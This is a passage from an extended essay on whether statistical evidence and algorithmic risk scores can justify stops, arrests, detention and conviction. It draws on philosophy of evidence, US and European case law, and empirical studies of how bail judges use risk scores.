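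This argument applies better to person-based prediction than to bus companies. A young man whom police stop every week because of his age, his street and his cousin's record gains little by staying out of trouble. The argument has limits, as its proponents acknowledge. Where incentives are unaffected, they see no practical reason to reject an accurate statistic merely because it is insensitive.

Michael Pardo, another legal scholar, argues that the law needs safety rather than sensitivity. Safety means roughly that the court could not easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre question what safety would add and defend their account against Pardo's counterexamples.

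### Errors that need an explanation

Smith has a different objection, that a court can't apply the sensitivity test. In his example, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of them has paid. Police catch Joe with a television and know nothing else about him. The evidence is sensitive if Joe is a thief who would have left without a television had he not stolen one, but not if he is the one who paid. The court would therefore need to know whether Joe is guilty before it could use the test. And it would be wrong to convict him on the 99% probability alone, whether or not he is guilty.

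Evidence gives a conclusion what Smith calls normic support when the conclusion would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If a witness swears that she saw Joe steal the television and he didn't, something must explain her testimony, such as a lie or a hallucination. If the evidence against Joe is only statistical and he is the customer who paid, his innocence needs no such explanation, because one customer did pay.

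Smith proposes normic support as a minimum condition for a verdict, which a court could combine with a probability threshold. The threshold would still be needed because witnesses can go wrong in so many ways that their testimony may have normic support and still be quite likely to be false. A court can at least apply Smith's test to the evidence in front of it without first deciding who is guilty. But he concedes that he hasn't explained why normic support should matter in law, whereas Enoch and colleagues do give a reason why sensitivity should.

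### A match in a DNA database

DNA evidence is awkward for anyone who thinks statistics alone can never justify a conviction. In a cold hit, police compare a crime-scene sample with a database and match it to someone whom nothing else connects to the crime. An expert then testifies how rare the profile is. American courts have convicted people on little more than this, according to Smith, although other such prosecutions have ended in acquittals or failed on appeal.

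Enoch and colleagues can accept these convictions, because police would probably not have found the man's DNA at the scene if he had not committed the crime. The incentive problem also seems to disappear, because a would-be offender can hardly know in advance whether DNA from the scene will match his. The convictions fail Smith's test, because two people may share a profile by pure chance, and that needs no special explanation. Smith allows that this may be a reason to doubt his test rather than the convictions. Di Bello argues in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if cold hits fail the test, so does virtually every other kind of trial evidence. For example, a witness may have seen a stranger who happened to look like the defendant.

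One of Thomson's examples has the same structure as DNA evidence, though she doesn't discuss DNA. A witness sees a killer who is one-legged, left-handed, entirely bald and extremely tall, and only one man in ten million has all four features. Among a billion men, 100 would fit, so the chance that Mullins, who is one of them, is the killer is 1%. But if the witness also saw that the killer had a single eye in the middle of his forehead, and Mullins is the only such man alive, then only Mullins fits the description.

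The weight of a DNA match depends largely on how many other people the profile fits. In *People v. Puckett*, one of the cases Smith cites, the sample had degraded, and the partial profile fitted about one person in 1.1 million. The database held about 338,000 people, so a search had roughly a one-in-four chance of matching someone even if the killer wasn't in the database.

A DNA statistic also differs from a risk score because it starts from a sample that somebody left and measures how few people other than the defendant could have left it. A risk score measures how often people like the defendant offend, without any trace linking him to a particular crime. This difference probably explains why courts that distrust market shares accept DNA. It also makes a face match more like DNA than like a risk score, though a face match rules out far fewer people, as the ten wrong faces per search in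 the French example show. Even a perfect DNA match proves only who left the sample, and the defendant may have left it when he visited the flat the day before.

### One man, two risks

The examples so far take the percentage for granted, as Enoch and colleagues acknowledge. For a real person, more than one percentage is usually correct. Suppose a defendant, Marc, is 22, has one earlier arrest and a steady job, and has never missed a hearing. The court's files on people it released before trial show the following.

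| Group that includes people like Marc | People | Arrested again | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 25 with an earlier arrest | 2,000 | 440 | 22% |
| Employed people who attended every hearing | 3,000 | 120 | 4% |
| People who fit both descriptions | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Both 22% and 4% are correct. If the court flags everyone above 15%, it flags Marc when it groups him with young men who have a record, but not when it groups him with employed men who turn up. Philosophers call this dependence on the choice of group the reference-class problem.

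The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The narrowest class here has 20 members, and two new arrests among 20 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. That range includes both figures the court was choosing between. Adding another fact, such as that Marc lives with his sister, might leave three people in the class, or none.

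Software that weighs the entries together returns a single figure, but its designers still chose which entries to use and how to combine them. Two well-made tools could give Marc scores of 6% and 19%, and both could be accurate on average across all defendants. A claim of 98% precision has the same weakness, because the figure may be correct for the people the system flags as a group but far too high for those with Marc's history.

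American courts faced this problem in the case of Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught at a New York airport with about 427 grams of heroin in balloons he had swallowed. He had made seven earlier trips, and the trial judge estimated how much heroin he had carried on them from the amounts found on other Nigerian couriers at the same airport. The appeals court rejected the estimate and asked for evidence specific to Shonubi. Mark Colyvan and two colleagues later pointed out in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001) that Shonubi also belonged to other classes, such as toll collectors.

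Enoch and colleagues note that witnesses have reference classes too. A witness who is right 70% of the time overall may do much worse at night. But a lawyer can ask her about the light and the distance, whereas a judge who sees only Marc's score can't tell which description of him it was based on.

### What a mistake costs

Thomson argues that how sure a person needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Someone who says there is cold chicken in the fridge needn't check if the worst result is a wasted walk to the kitchen, but he should check if relying on the statement could lead to something terrible. For police and courts, that means comparing the harm of acting against the wrong person with the harm of failing to act against the right one.

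| Act | What a mistake costs the person | What the law generally requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a patrol | Little for any one resident, but more checks in the area | No suspicion of anyone |
| Stopping | Minutes of liberty, sometimes a search | In the US, reasonable suspicion |
| Arresting | Hours or days in custody | In the US, probable cause; under the European Convention, reasonable suspicion of an offence |
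| Detaining before trial | Weeks or months in jail, perhaps a lost job | A judge's reasons for expecting flight, danger or interference with the case |
| Convicting | Punishment and a criminal record | In the US and England, proof beyond reasonable doubt |

Enoch and colleagues suggest that some decisions about allocating resources may give no reason to be suspicious of statistics. Assigning patrols seems to be a good example, because a commander who sends officers to a district because of past car thefts is not accusing anyone. A problem arises if those officers treat the forecast as a reason to suspect whoever is there.

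Cohen also observed that reasonable people bet only on things that somebody can settle later. They can bet that there was a Roman settlement at Banbury, for example, and then excavate the site. Jurors can't check their verdict this way, because they have normally seen all the evidence they are going to get. A stop is more like the excavation, since the officer acts on uncertain grounds in order to find out more. This helps to explain why a stop needs less evidence than a verdict, but it supports the lower standard only if the officer really does try to find out more.

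Detention before trial is harder, because the judge has to predict, and nobody can yet ask whether the evidence would have been different if the defendant had stayed in town. Thomson's forward-looking evidence can help here. A one-way ticket or a threat to a witness suggests a plan that could bring about the flight or the harm. Marc's 22% isn't evidence of any plan, and it would have been the same if he had spent the week preparing for his hearing.

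### Reasonable suspicion

The US Supreme Court set the modern standard for stops in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). A Cleveland detective had watched two men walk past a shop window and look in about a dozen times between them, and confer with a third man. He suspected they were planning a robbery, patted all three down and found guns on two of them. The Court upheld the search although he lacked the probable cause needed for an arrest. It held that an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts", not just a hunch. In *United States v. Cortez* (1981), it added that the suspicion must concern the particular person stopped, a requirement lawyers call individualised suspicion.

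The Supreme Court has never expressed the standard for a stop as a percentage, so nothing in the standard's wording rules out a stop with a one-in-seven chance of being right. The Court has been more specific about which grounds count. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), it said that presence in a high-crime area is not enough by itself but counts alongside other facts, such as running away at the sight of police. It would probably treat a place-based forecast similarly.

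*Kansas v. Glover* (2020) came closer to allowing a stop on a database match alone. A deputy looked up a truck's plate, learned that its owner had lost his licence, and stopped it without checking who was driving. The Court upheld the stop because owners usually drive their own vehicles. It added that the deputy would have had no reasonable suspicion if the owner was in his sixties and the deputy had seen a woman in her twenties driving. The database entry identified a named person who would be committing an offence by driving, which is a much stronger basis for a stop than a pattern shared by thousands of drivers.

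Andrew Ferguson, an American law professor, has asked whether data can supply reasonable suspicion. In *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (2012), he compared forecasts with informants' tips and high-crime areas, and argued that a forecast should count only when combined with what the officer observes. In *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015), he considered data about people and argued that the *Terry* standard developed when officers knew very little about the strangers they were watching.

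Suppose McFadden could have photographed the two men and learned within seconds about old robberies, unpaid debts and criminal friends. He would have had specific facts about these men that he could state in court. Those facts might satisfy the wording of the test even if the men were only waiting for a bus. Ferguson fears that such data will make the standard too easy to meet. He suggests that courts require a link between the data and the suspected conduct, and he points out that the same databases could also clear people.

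Police can also use a person's own conduct as a pretext for acting on a statistic. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a traffic stop is lawful if the driver has broken a traffic rule, whatever the officer's real motive. The stop of Grace Knowles fits that pattern, since police stopped her for her use of the left-hand lane after software had flagged her vehicle.

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows arrest on reasonable suspicion of an offence. In *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v. the United Kingdom* (1990), the European Court of Human Rights said that this requires facts or information that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed the offence. Two of the applicants had been convicted of terrorist offences about seven years earlier, but the Court held that those convictions could not be the sole basis for arresting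 them. An arrest based only on a score calculated from someone's criminal record would face the same difficulty.

Article 5 also allows detention where it is reasonably necessary to prevent an offence, but in *Guzzardi v. Italy* (1980) the Court limited this to a concrete and specific offence. It ruled out general prevention aimed at people whom the authorities think prone to crime. A high risk score does not identify a specific offence. Short stops may fall outside Article 5. In *Gillan and Quinton* (2010), the Court relied instead on the right to private life when it ruled against Britain's power to stop and search people without suspicion.

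### Evidence about this person

A reviewer who signs off on a flag because it seems plausible adds no evidence. In the 10,000-person example, the system flagged 575 people, 80 of them correctly. Suppose officers make one independent inquiry about each person flagged, and it turns up something incriminating for 60% of the 80 real offenders and 3% of the 495 harmless people. That would leave 48 offenders and about 15 harmless people under suspicion, so about 76% of the remaining suspects would be offenders. If the officers only agree with the score, the figure stays at 14%, no matter how many of them sign.

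The inquiry must draw on evidence that the score doesn't already reflect, and that evidence must bear on the suspicion that prompted the flag, which Knowles's lane use did not. Reviewers can apply the philosophers' tests by asking whether they would have this evidence if the person had done nothing, and whether, if the evidence is misleading, there would have to be a reason why.

The driver near the port would have the same route, late hours and eleven trips if she were innocent, but she might give the officer a different account. If she says she was visiting her father in a hospice, and the hospice has no record of him, the officer has caught her in an apparent lie about the trips that got her flagged, which is evidence the plate data did not contain.

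## Responsibility, reasons and the right to challenge a decision

The case for human review has so far rested on the information a reviewer can obtain, but software may one day obtain as much. Some arguments for human review would hold even then. They concern who is responsible for the use of force, whether the suspect can dispute the grounds for it, and whether anyone has the power to spare the suspect.

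### Who answers for a wrongful arrest

The argument from answerability has four steps.

1. The state may use force on a person only if there is someone whom others can hold to account for it.
2. It is fair to hold someone to account only if he knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
3. A machine cannot answer for anything, and the makers of a learning system may be unable to foresee what it will do in a given case.
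4. So a person who knows the facts, and is free to refuse, must decide whether to use force.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel starts from the usual way of assigning blame for what machines do. The manufacturer tells the buyer what the machine will do, and the buyer accepts responsibility for that by switching it on. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes. Learning machines upset this arrangement because they can change their own rules while they run. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The operator did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would do. Nobody had enough control to deserve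 the blame, and Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

The responsibility gap is narrower in policing than in the lift example. Many risk scores keep the same weights until someone updates them, and a police force can measure a system's error rate before relying on it. A police chief who adopted the system in the 10,000-person example could know that about 495 of every 575 flags would be wrong. He could answer for accepting that rate, but not in the same way for the decision to stop a particular driver, because he knew nothing about her.

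Matthias rejects the idea of pairing the machine with a human expert. His example is software that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, where a machine that needed an expert would be useless. This objection is weak against human review of arrests, since an officer has to be there anyway, but stronger against human review of video searches. An investigator can check the clip that software returns from 800 hours of footage, but he can hardly be responsible for the footage it didn't return.

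In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) warns that a person who oversees an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They shut off the backup pumps because they thought there was too much water. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish also discusses the Air France plane that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Under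 the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a bad handover causes a crash, only the pilot can have failed.

Responsibility can be divided similarly in face matching. If the vendor specifies that a match is only a lead that an officer must verify, an officer who arrests the wrong man has failed, while the software has worked as specified. Elish's evidence is limited to a few accidents, and she writes about how the American press and public assign blame, not about legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, where people blamed the manufacturer for the overdoses.

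The second step of the argument partly resolves her objection. An officer who sees only a score and has a minute to approve it lacks the knowledge and freedom that make blame fair, so he is not the answerable person the argument requires. The people who bought the system and designed his job bear more responsibility. The practical part of her objection remains, because a police force required to have a human reviewer may choose the cheapest one and then blame him when something goes wrong.

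Accountability can also make a reviewer timid. The mathematician Cédric Villani, then a member of the French parliament, warned of this in his 2018 report on AI for the government. He wrote that a judge will find it far easier to follow an algorithm that presents a prisoner as dangerous than to study the file and free him, and that an officer will find it easier to drive a prescribed patrol route than to object to it. Anyone who departs from the output has to defend that choice. If a judge overrides a high score and the man she releases attacks someone, her mistake is public, whereas nobody would have learned that he was harmless if she had wrongly detained him. Requiring people to justify only their overrides therefore encourages them to approve the output.

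### Reasons that a suspect can dispute

A separate argument concerns what the state owes the person it detains.

1. The state owes anyone it detains reasons that he can dispute.
2. Disputing them is pointless unless whoever listens can recognise a good answer and change the decision.
3. A risk score alone offers neither reasons of this kind nor anyone to listen.
4. So a person must give the reasons and hear the answer.

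Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects this argument but gives a good example of its appeal. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom the data scientist Cathy O'Neil described in a book. Taylor lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check using data from the web had flagged her by mistake. Nobody found the error until one conscientious official looked into it.

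Taylor needed a hearing because the system was wrong, but a defendant could also have reason to dispute a decision based on an accurate system. He may accept that 30 in 100 people like him are arrested again and still argue that a 30% risk is too low to justify jailing him before trial.

Suspects often can't make either kind of challenge. Cilevičs (2020), in *Justice par algorithme*, a report to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, notes that private suppliers may invoke intellectual property to withhold their source code, and that the people affected can't easily contest some AI techniques. The University of Luxembourg's *AI in law enforcement and criminal justice contexts* (2025) reports that in 2021 the European Parliament linked the difficulty of challenging AI outputs in court to the presumption of innocence and the right to silence. The Parliament called for stronger procedural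 rights but didn't settle what they would be. The right to examine witnesses, for instance, might extend to the software's developer or even its source code.

A sceptic will reply that people often invent their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right most often, but when asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position unprompted. An officer may be equally mistaken about why he stopped a car, or he may lie. The official reason for stopping Grace Knowles was her lane use, but the stop followed a software flag. With an algorithm, by contrast, an auditor can change one entry in a file and run the algorithm again to see whether the score changes. Huq adds that designers fix the grounds for a machine's decision in advance, so officials may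 find them harder to tamper with afterwards than a court's stated reasons.

This is a strong point about motives, but a court can test a reason without knowing whether it was the real motive. If an officer says that a car had made eleven night trips to the port, the driver can deny the trips or explain them, and a judge can decide whether eleven trips were enough. An audit could show that a tool scores men from one district too high, but it would not reveal that the missed hearing in a defendant's file was really his brother's, because the code would have correctly processed a false entry. The comparison also favours the algorithm only if somebody outside the company can run the audit, which trade secrecy may prevent.

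### Mercy, and who receives it

Suppose the hospice rings the driver to say that her father is dying, and she drives there at 30 km/h over the limit. A camera measures her speed correctly, and the law makes no exception for her. An officer who stops her may still let her go with a warning. The argument from dignity and mercy generalises from cases like this.

1. Whoever decides to punish or detain a person should be able to understand his situation.
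2. Someone who understands it will sometimes see good reason not to enforce a rule that plainly applies.
3. Software can apply the exceptions its designers wrote, but it can't understand a person or choose to spare him.
4. So a person must have the power to decline.

Mercy differs from Aristotle's equity, in which a judge asks what the lawmaker would have wanted. An officer who shows mercy accepts that the lawmaker wanted a fine but is lenient anyway.

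The third step is the hardest to prove. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle, and they leave open whether algorithms ever will be. They add that automation favours whatever is easy to count, which changes the nature of the decision. But they don't think adding a human reviewer solves the problem, because people often check algorithmic output badly. A language model could already recognise the driver's plea and recommend a warning. It is harder to say whether the model would understand her, and a police force has to act before that question is settled.

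Huq doubts that dignity favours human judges. In a crowded court, a powerful stranger may air a defendant's faults in public, dislike him and decide his case in minutes. An impersonal machine might spare him some of that humiliation. Huq also points out that mercy is a gift to which nobody has a right. But being able to ask for mercy matters too. If a state abolished pardons, prisoners would lose the chance to ask for one, even though they have no right to receive it.

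A more serious problem is that prejudice affects who receives leniency. In *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello studied speeding tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol. Officers there often record a lower speed than the true one, which reduces the fine. Minority drivers were less likely than white drivers to get this discount, and Goncalves and Mello estimated that 42% of officers discriminated. A camera that fined everyone by the same table would not have favoured anyone this way.

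Goncalves and Mello could detect the bias because the discounts left a pattern in the ticket records. A police force that records its officers' leniency can look for the same pattern and deal with the officers responsible. Abolishing leniency would achieve equality by giving every driver the full fine, including the one on her way to the hospice, and it wouldn't change where the cameras are placed. The argument therefore supports only a limited conclusion, that someone should have a supervised power to decline to enforce a penalty. A prosecutor could hold that power, so it doesn't require a human to review every flag.

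### Why policing differs from lending

Police and courts differ from banks mainly in the force they can use. A bank's algorithm can also refuse people without a hearing, but the bank can only withhold money, and few would insist that a banker reconsider every application. For police and courts, Cilevičs lists surveillance, arrest, search, detention and physical force, up to lethal force, and notes that international human rights law requires independent judicial control of these powers.

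A bank can also correct most of its mistakes by offering the loan a month later and paying compensation. A court can compensate a man for a month in jail, but it can't give him the month back, and by then he may have lost his job or his flat.

Secrecy makes police errors harder to find. American lenders must tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for the refusal, so she knows about the decision and can start to challenge it. But police can't usually warn a suspect that they are investigating him, because he might flee or destroy evidence. Software may flag a driver for months, and she may never learn of it, even if police stop her for a traffic offence.

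A loan applicant can try another bank, but a suspect can't choose another police force or opt out. Avoiding number-plate readers may mean giving up driving. These contrasts aren't absolute. Credit scores are also hard to escape, and losing a home over a bad score does more harm than a ten-minute police stop. But an arrest or a remand in custody combines all four features, so the case for human review is strongest there.

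### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

Huq sets out the fullest case against a right to a human decision. He argues that every machine decision already involves people, because people design and train every system. The right must therefore be about timing, and require a person to step in after the machine has classified somebody. Huq considers four possible justifications for this timing: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and the wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them supports a general right.

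His main worry is that review may add more mistakes than it removes. Limiting review to people who appeal against a bad result doesn't solve this, because alongside the Catherine Taylors there will be what Huq calls Elizabeth Taylors, whom the machine classified correctly and who hope to get the decision overturned anyway. Wealth and education may be better predictors than innocence of who appeals. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* makes the same point about exam grades, since wealthy parents might persuade an examiner to raise a low grade that was right.

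An invented example shows how this could happen. A tool detains 1,000 defendants, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of those 100 appeal, and so do 200 of the dangerous defendants. A reviewer releases 50 harmless people and 60 dangerous ones. The number of errors rises from 100 to 110, with 50 harmless people still in jail and 60 dangerous people released. Whether the appeals did harm overall depends on how a court weighs the errors. If it considers one wrongful detention as bad as two wrongful releases, the weighted total falls from 200 to 160, and the appeals did more good than harm.

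Huq also argues that new facts often can't change a decision. Where the law consists of closed rules, a hearing adds little. Under a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, for example, the only question is how fast the driver was going, whereas under a duty to drive reasonably, drivers can argue about whether they drove reasonably. If a tool ignores a fact that does matter, Huq would rather add it to the tool, so that everyone benefits, than correct the error for the few who complain.

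Huq's uncomfortable answer to Catherine Taylor is that a mistake in her case does not by itself prove that anyone wronged her, since even the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt allows some innocent people to be convicted. He thinks the important question is whether the system that classified her was flawed, so he proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Statisticians call a risk score calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people who score 0.3 go on to offend. Huq uses the term more broadly, for a tool that has sound training data, meets industry standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. Experts would inspect the code and test how the tool behaves in use. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his position more simply as a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

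He limits this right to decisions that machines can make well. There must be enough past data and something measurable to predict, and the decision must not have an ethical component. This excludes most trials, but he thinks the right covers the predictions courts make about bail and sentencing.

### Judges who disagree

Another argument against human decisions is that they can be unfair between defendants. Courts should treat like cases alike, but two judges given the same file may reach different results, so a defendant's liberty depends partly on which judge hears the case. A single algorithm produces the same result for the same file every time.

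Huq takes his evidence from American federal sentencing. The federal guidelines work like a simple algorithm, converting the offence and the criminal record into a range of months. They bound judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*. The legal scholar Crystal Yang found that differences between judges then doubled, and that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could receive six months more. Some studies also found wider racial gaps. Although Villani worried about deference, he conceded that algorithms don't tire, whereas judges sometimes free fewer prisoners late in the day. The best-known study behind that claim, of Israeli parole hearings, is disputed because the cases did not come up in random order.

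The sentencing evidence is better, though it has limits. Judges after *Booker* were choosing sentences, which depends on their views on punishment as well as their reading of the facts. Huq himself accepts that a disparity alone doesn't prove that a system is flawed. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, and an algorithm that overrates the risk of seasonal workers will do so in every court that uses it. When judges disagree, a defendant can at least hope that an appeal court will see his case differently. Automation also doesn't guarantee one answer across a country, because two counties may buy different tools, and Marc could score 6% in one and 19% in the other.

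### What calibration leaves open

Courts could adopt Huq's right and keep human review as well. Audits find faults that affect whole groups, and individual complaints can reveal that an audit is needed, as he acknowledges. His main objection to human review is that reviewers may add errors, but he also thinks authorities would usually do more good by spending money on testing the system than on rehearing single cases. That may be true of housing applications that arrive by the thousand, but it is less convincing for detention, where the harm to one person is large and a judge must usually hold a hearing anyway.

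Huq's own limit on machine decisions also applies more widely than he allows. Predicting whether Marc will be arrested again is a statistical task, but deciding that a 22% risk is enough to jail him is an ethical judgement, because it weighs his liberty against other people's safety. Huq could reply that a legislature would supply enough human judgement by setting one threshold for everybody in advance, but then nobody in the courtroom could consider whether 22% should be enough both for a man who would lose his job and for one who would also lose custody of his children.

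The right to a well-calibrated machine is also hard for a suspect to enforce. He would have to know that police had used a tool, obtain its error rates and pay an expert to question them. If police keep the tool secret, he may not get past the first step. Even if the tool passed every test and was right about 98% of the people it flagged, a man among the other 2% would still need someone to hear his explanation and release him.

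## How officers and judges use risk scores: the evidence

The case for a reviewer who looks for missing facts depends on reviewers noticing when a score is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right. Researchers have tested this mostly on American bail judges, because a forecast can be checked against whether a released defendant returns to court.

A reviewer can fail by accepting a bad score, rejecting a good one, or making exceptions more readily for some groups than for others. Because the remedies conflict, a court needs to know which of these problems it has. Pressing judges to follow the score, for example, will probably reduce bad overrides but increase uncritical approval.

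Risk scores make enough errors to leave reviewers plenty to correct. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on risk scores in criminal courts, most of it American. It reports that six tools used before trial were only moderately good at ranking defendants. Given one randomly chosen defendant who went on to offend or miss court and one who did neither, the tools would score the first higher between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most risk tools now in use rely on older statistical methods, not machine learning.

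### New York judges and the defendants they jailed

The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm uses data on about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on these cases and estimated what would have happened if it had made the bail decisions.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A researcher could assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same entries in their files. But that assumption is wrong if the judge jailed them because of something the files leave out, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

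Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the fact that New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges were more lenient than others. In an invented example, a strict judge and a lenient judge each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 800, and 160 of them miss court or offend. The lenient judge releases 900, so the court knows how all 900 behaved. The program picks the 100 riskiest of those 900 and treats them as jailed, leaving 800. If only 130 of those 800 missed court or offended, the program chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did, and nobody had to guess how a jailed person would have behaved. The method doesn't cover defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed, so the researchers had to simulate several possibilities for them.

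They estimated that the program could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and jail low-risk people accused of serious ones. A program trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that their errors came partly from inconsistency.

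"Crime" in these figures mostly means failing to appear in court. The program was more advanced than the points tables courts typically use, and no judge ever worked with it. The economist Ashesh Rambachan (2024) later analyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where they made those mistakes improved the results, but whether it should decide every case depended on how a court weighs crime against detention.

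### How overrides turn out

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city used risk scores that they could reject. The judges handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, they received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. About 16% of the recommendations were to detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

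Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court, however well she predicts. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%.

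About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. This fits Meehl's warning that experts too often see exceptions that seem to justify overriding a prediction. But the other 10% beat the algorithm, so some judges can improve decisions by overriding a score.

The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the score ignored. They did not override the score more often, and the defendants they chose did not look different in their recorded features. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. In the court's data, the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which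 is a weak predictor of risk. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became stricter with unrelated defendants, and their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges did not react this way, and they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

This description of good reviewers is tentative because it rests on about six people, 10% of the 62 judges. The main result also depends on the near-random assignment of cases and on estimates for defendants whom the judges jailed. Angelova and colleagues show that if they ignore the random assignment and make only the most and least favourable assumptions about jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

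The judges in this city also did little of the questioning and checking that the argument for human review relies on. They generally decided from the report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. The study is therefore good evidence about judges who reread a file, but weak evidence about an officer who asks a driver where she has been and telephones the hospice. Even so, the six or so better judges improved on the score using facts already in the report.

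### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A more direct test is to show judges the score in some cases and withhold it in others. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American tool that scores defendants on their age and criminal history. A local formula turned the scores into a recommendation to demand cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature. The latest analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,891 first arrests. The counts below are from the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, with the percentages rounded.

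| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (70%) | 716 (76%) |
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 195 (21%) | 162 (17%) |
| Judge harsher than the recommendation | 89 (9%) | 70 (7%) |

The left-hand column shows that judges agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without having seen it, because many cases are clear. Showing it to them raised agreement by only about six percentage points. Without this comparison, researchers would have found that judges agreed with the algorithm in about three-quarters of cases and might have concluded that the judges were deferring to it.

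Seeing the score did not make the judges' decisions measurably more accurate. They demanded cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble, and released people who went on to be arrested again, about as often with the score as without it. They also did not reliably choose the right recommendations to reject. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the score made judges more lenient with women, whatever their risk, and stricter with men it rated as risky. It found no substantial effect on racial differences.

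Following the score automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. This seems to contradict the study of 62 judges, in which the algorithm outperformed most of them. Part of the explanation is probably the threshold, since a tool can rank defendants well and still recommend bail too often. In cases where the judge did not see the score, the formula recommended cash bail in 36% and the judge imposed it in 25%. Angelova and colleagues removed this kind of difference by comparing each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county had set them.

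The comparison also depends on how bad a court considers each mistake. The judge's decisions were better if one unnecessary demand for cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data were not enough to show which was better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues had only interim data from a trial in one county, and they present their results mainly as an illustration of their statistical method. A judge who saw the scores in half the cases may have learned to guess them in the other half, which would hide some of the scores' effect. The researchers also tried a language model, Llama 3, in place of the score, and it too did worse than the judges. That is weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger.

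### Kentucky judges and the recommendation to release

Judges can also largely ignore a score. In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions and recommended release without cash bail for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the recommendation but had to give a reason, according to Kentucky Law Journal's *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*

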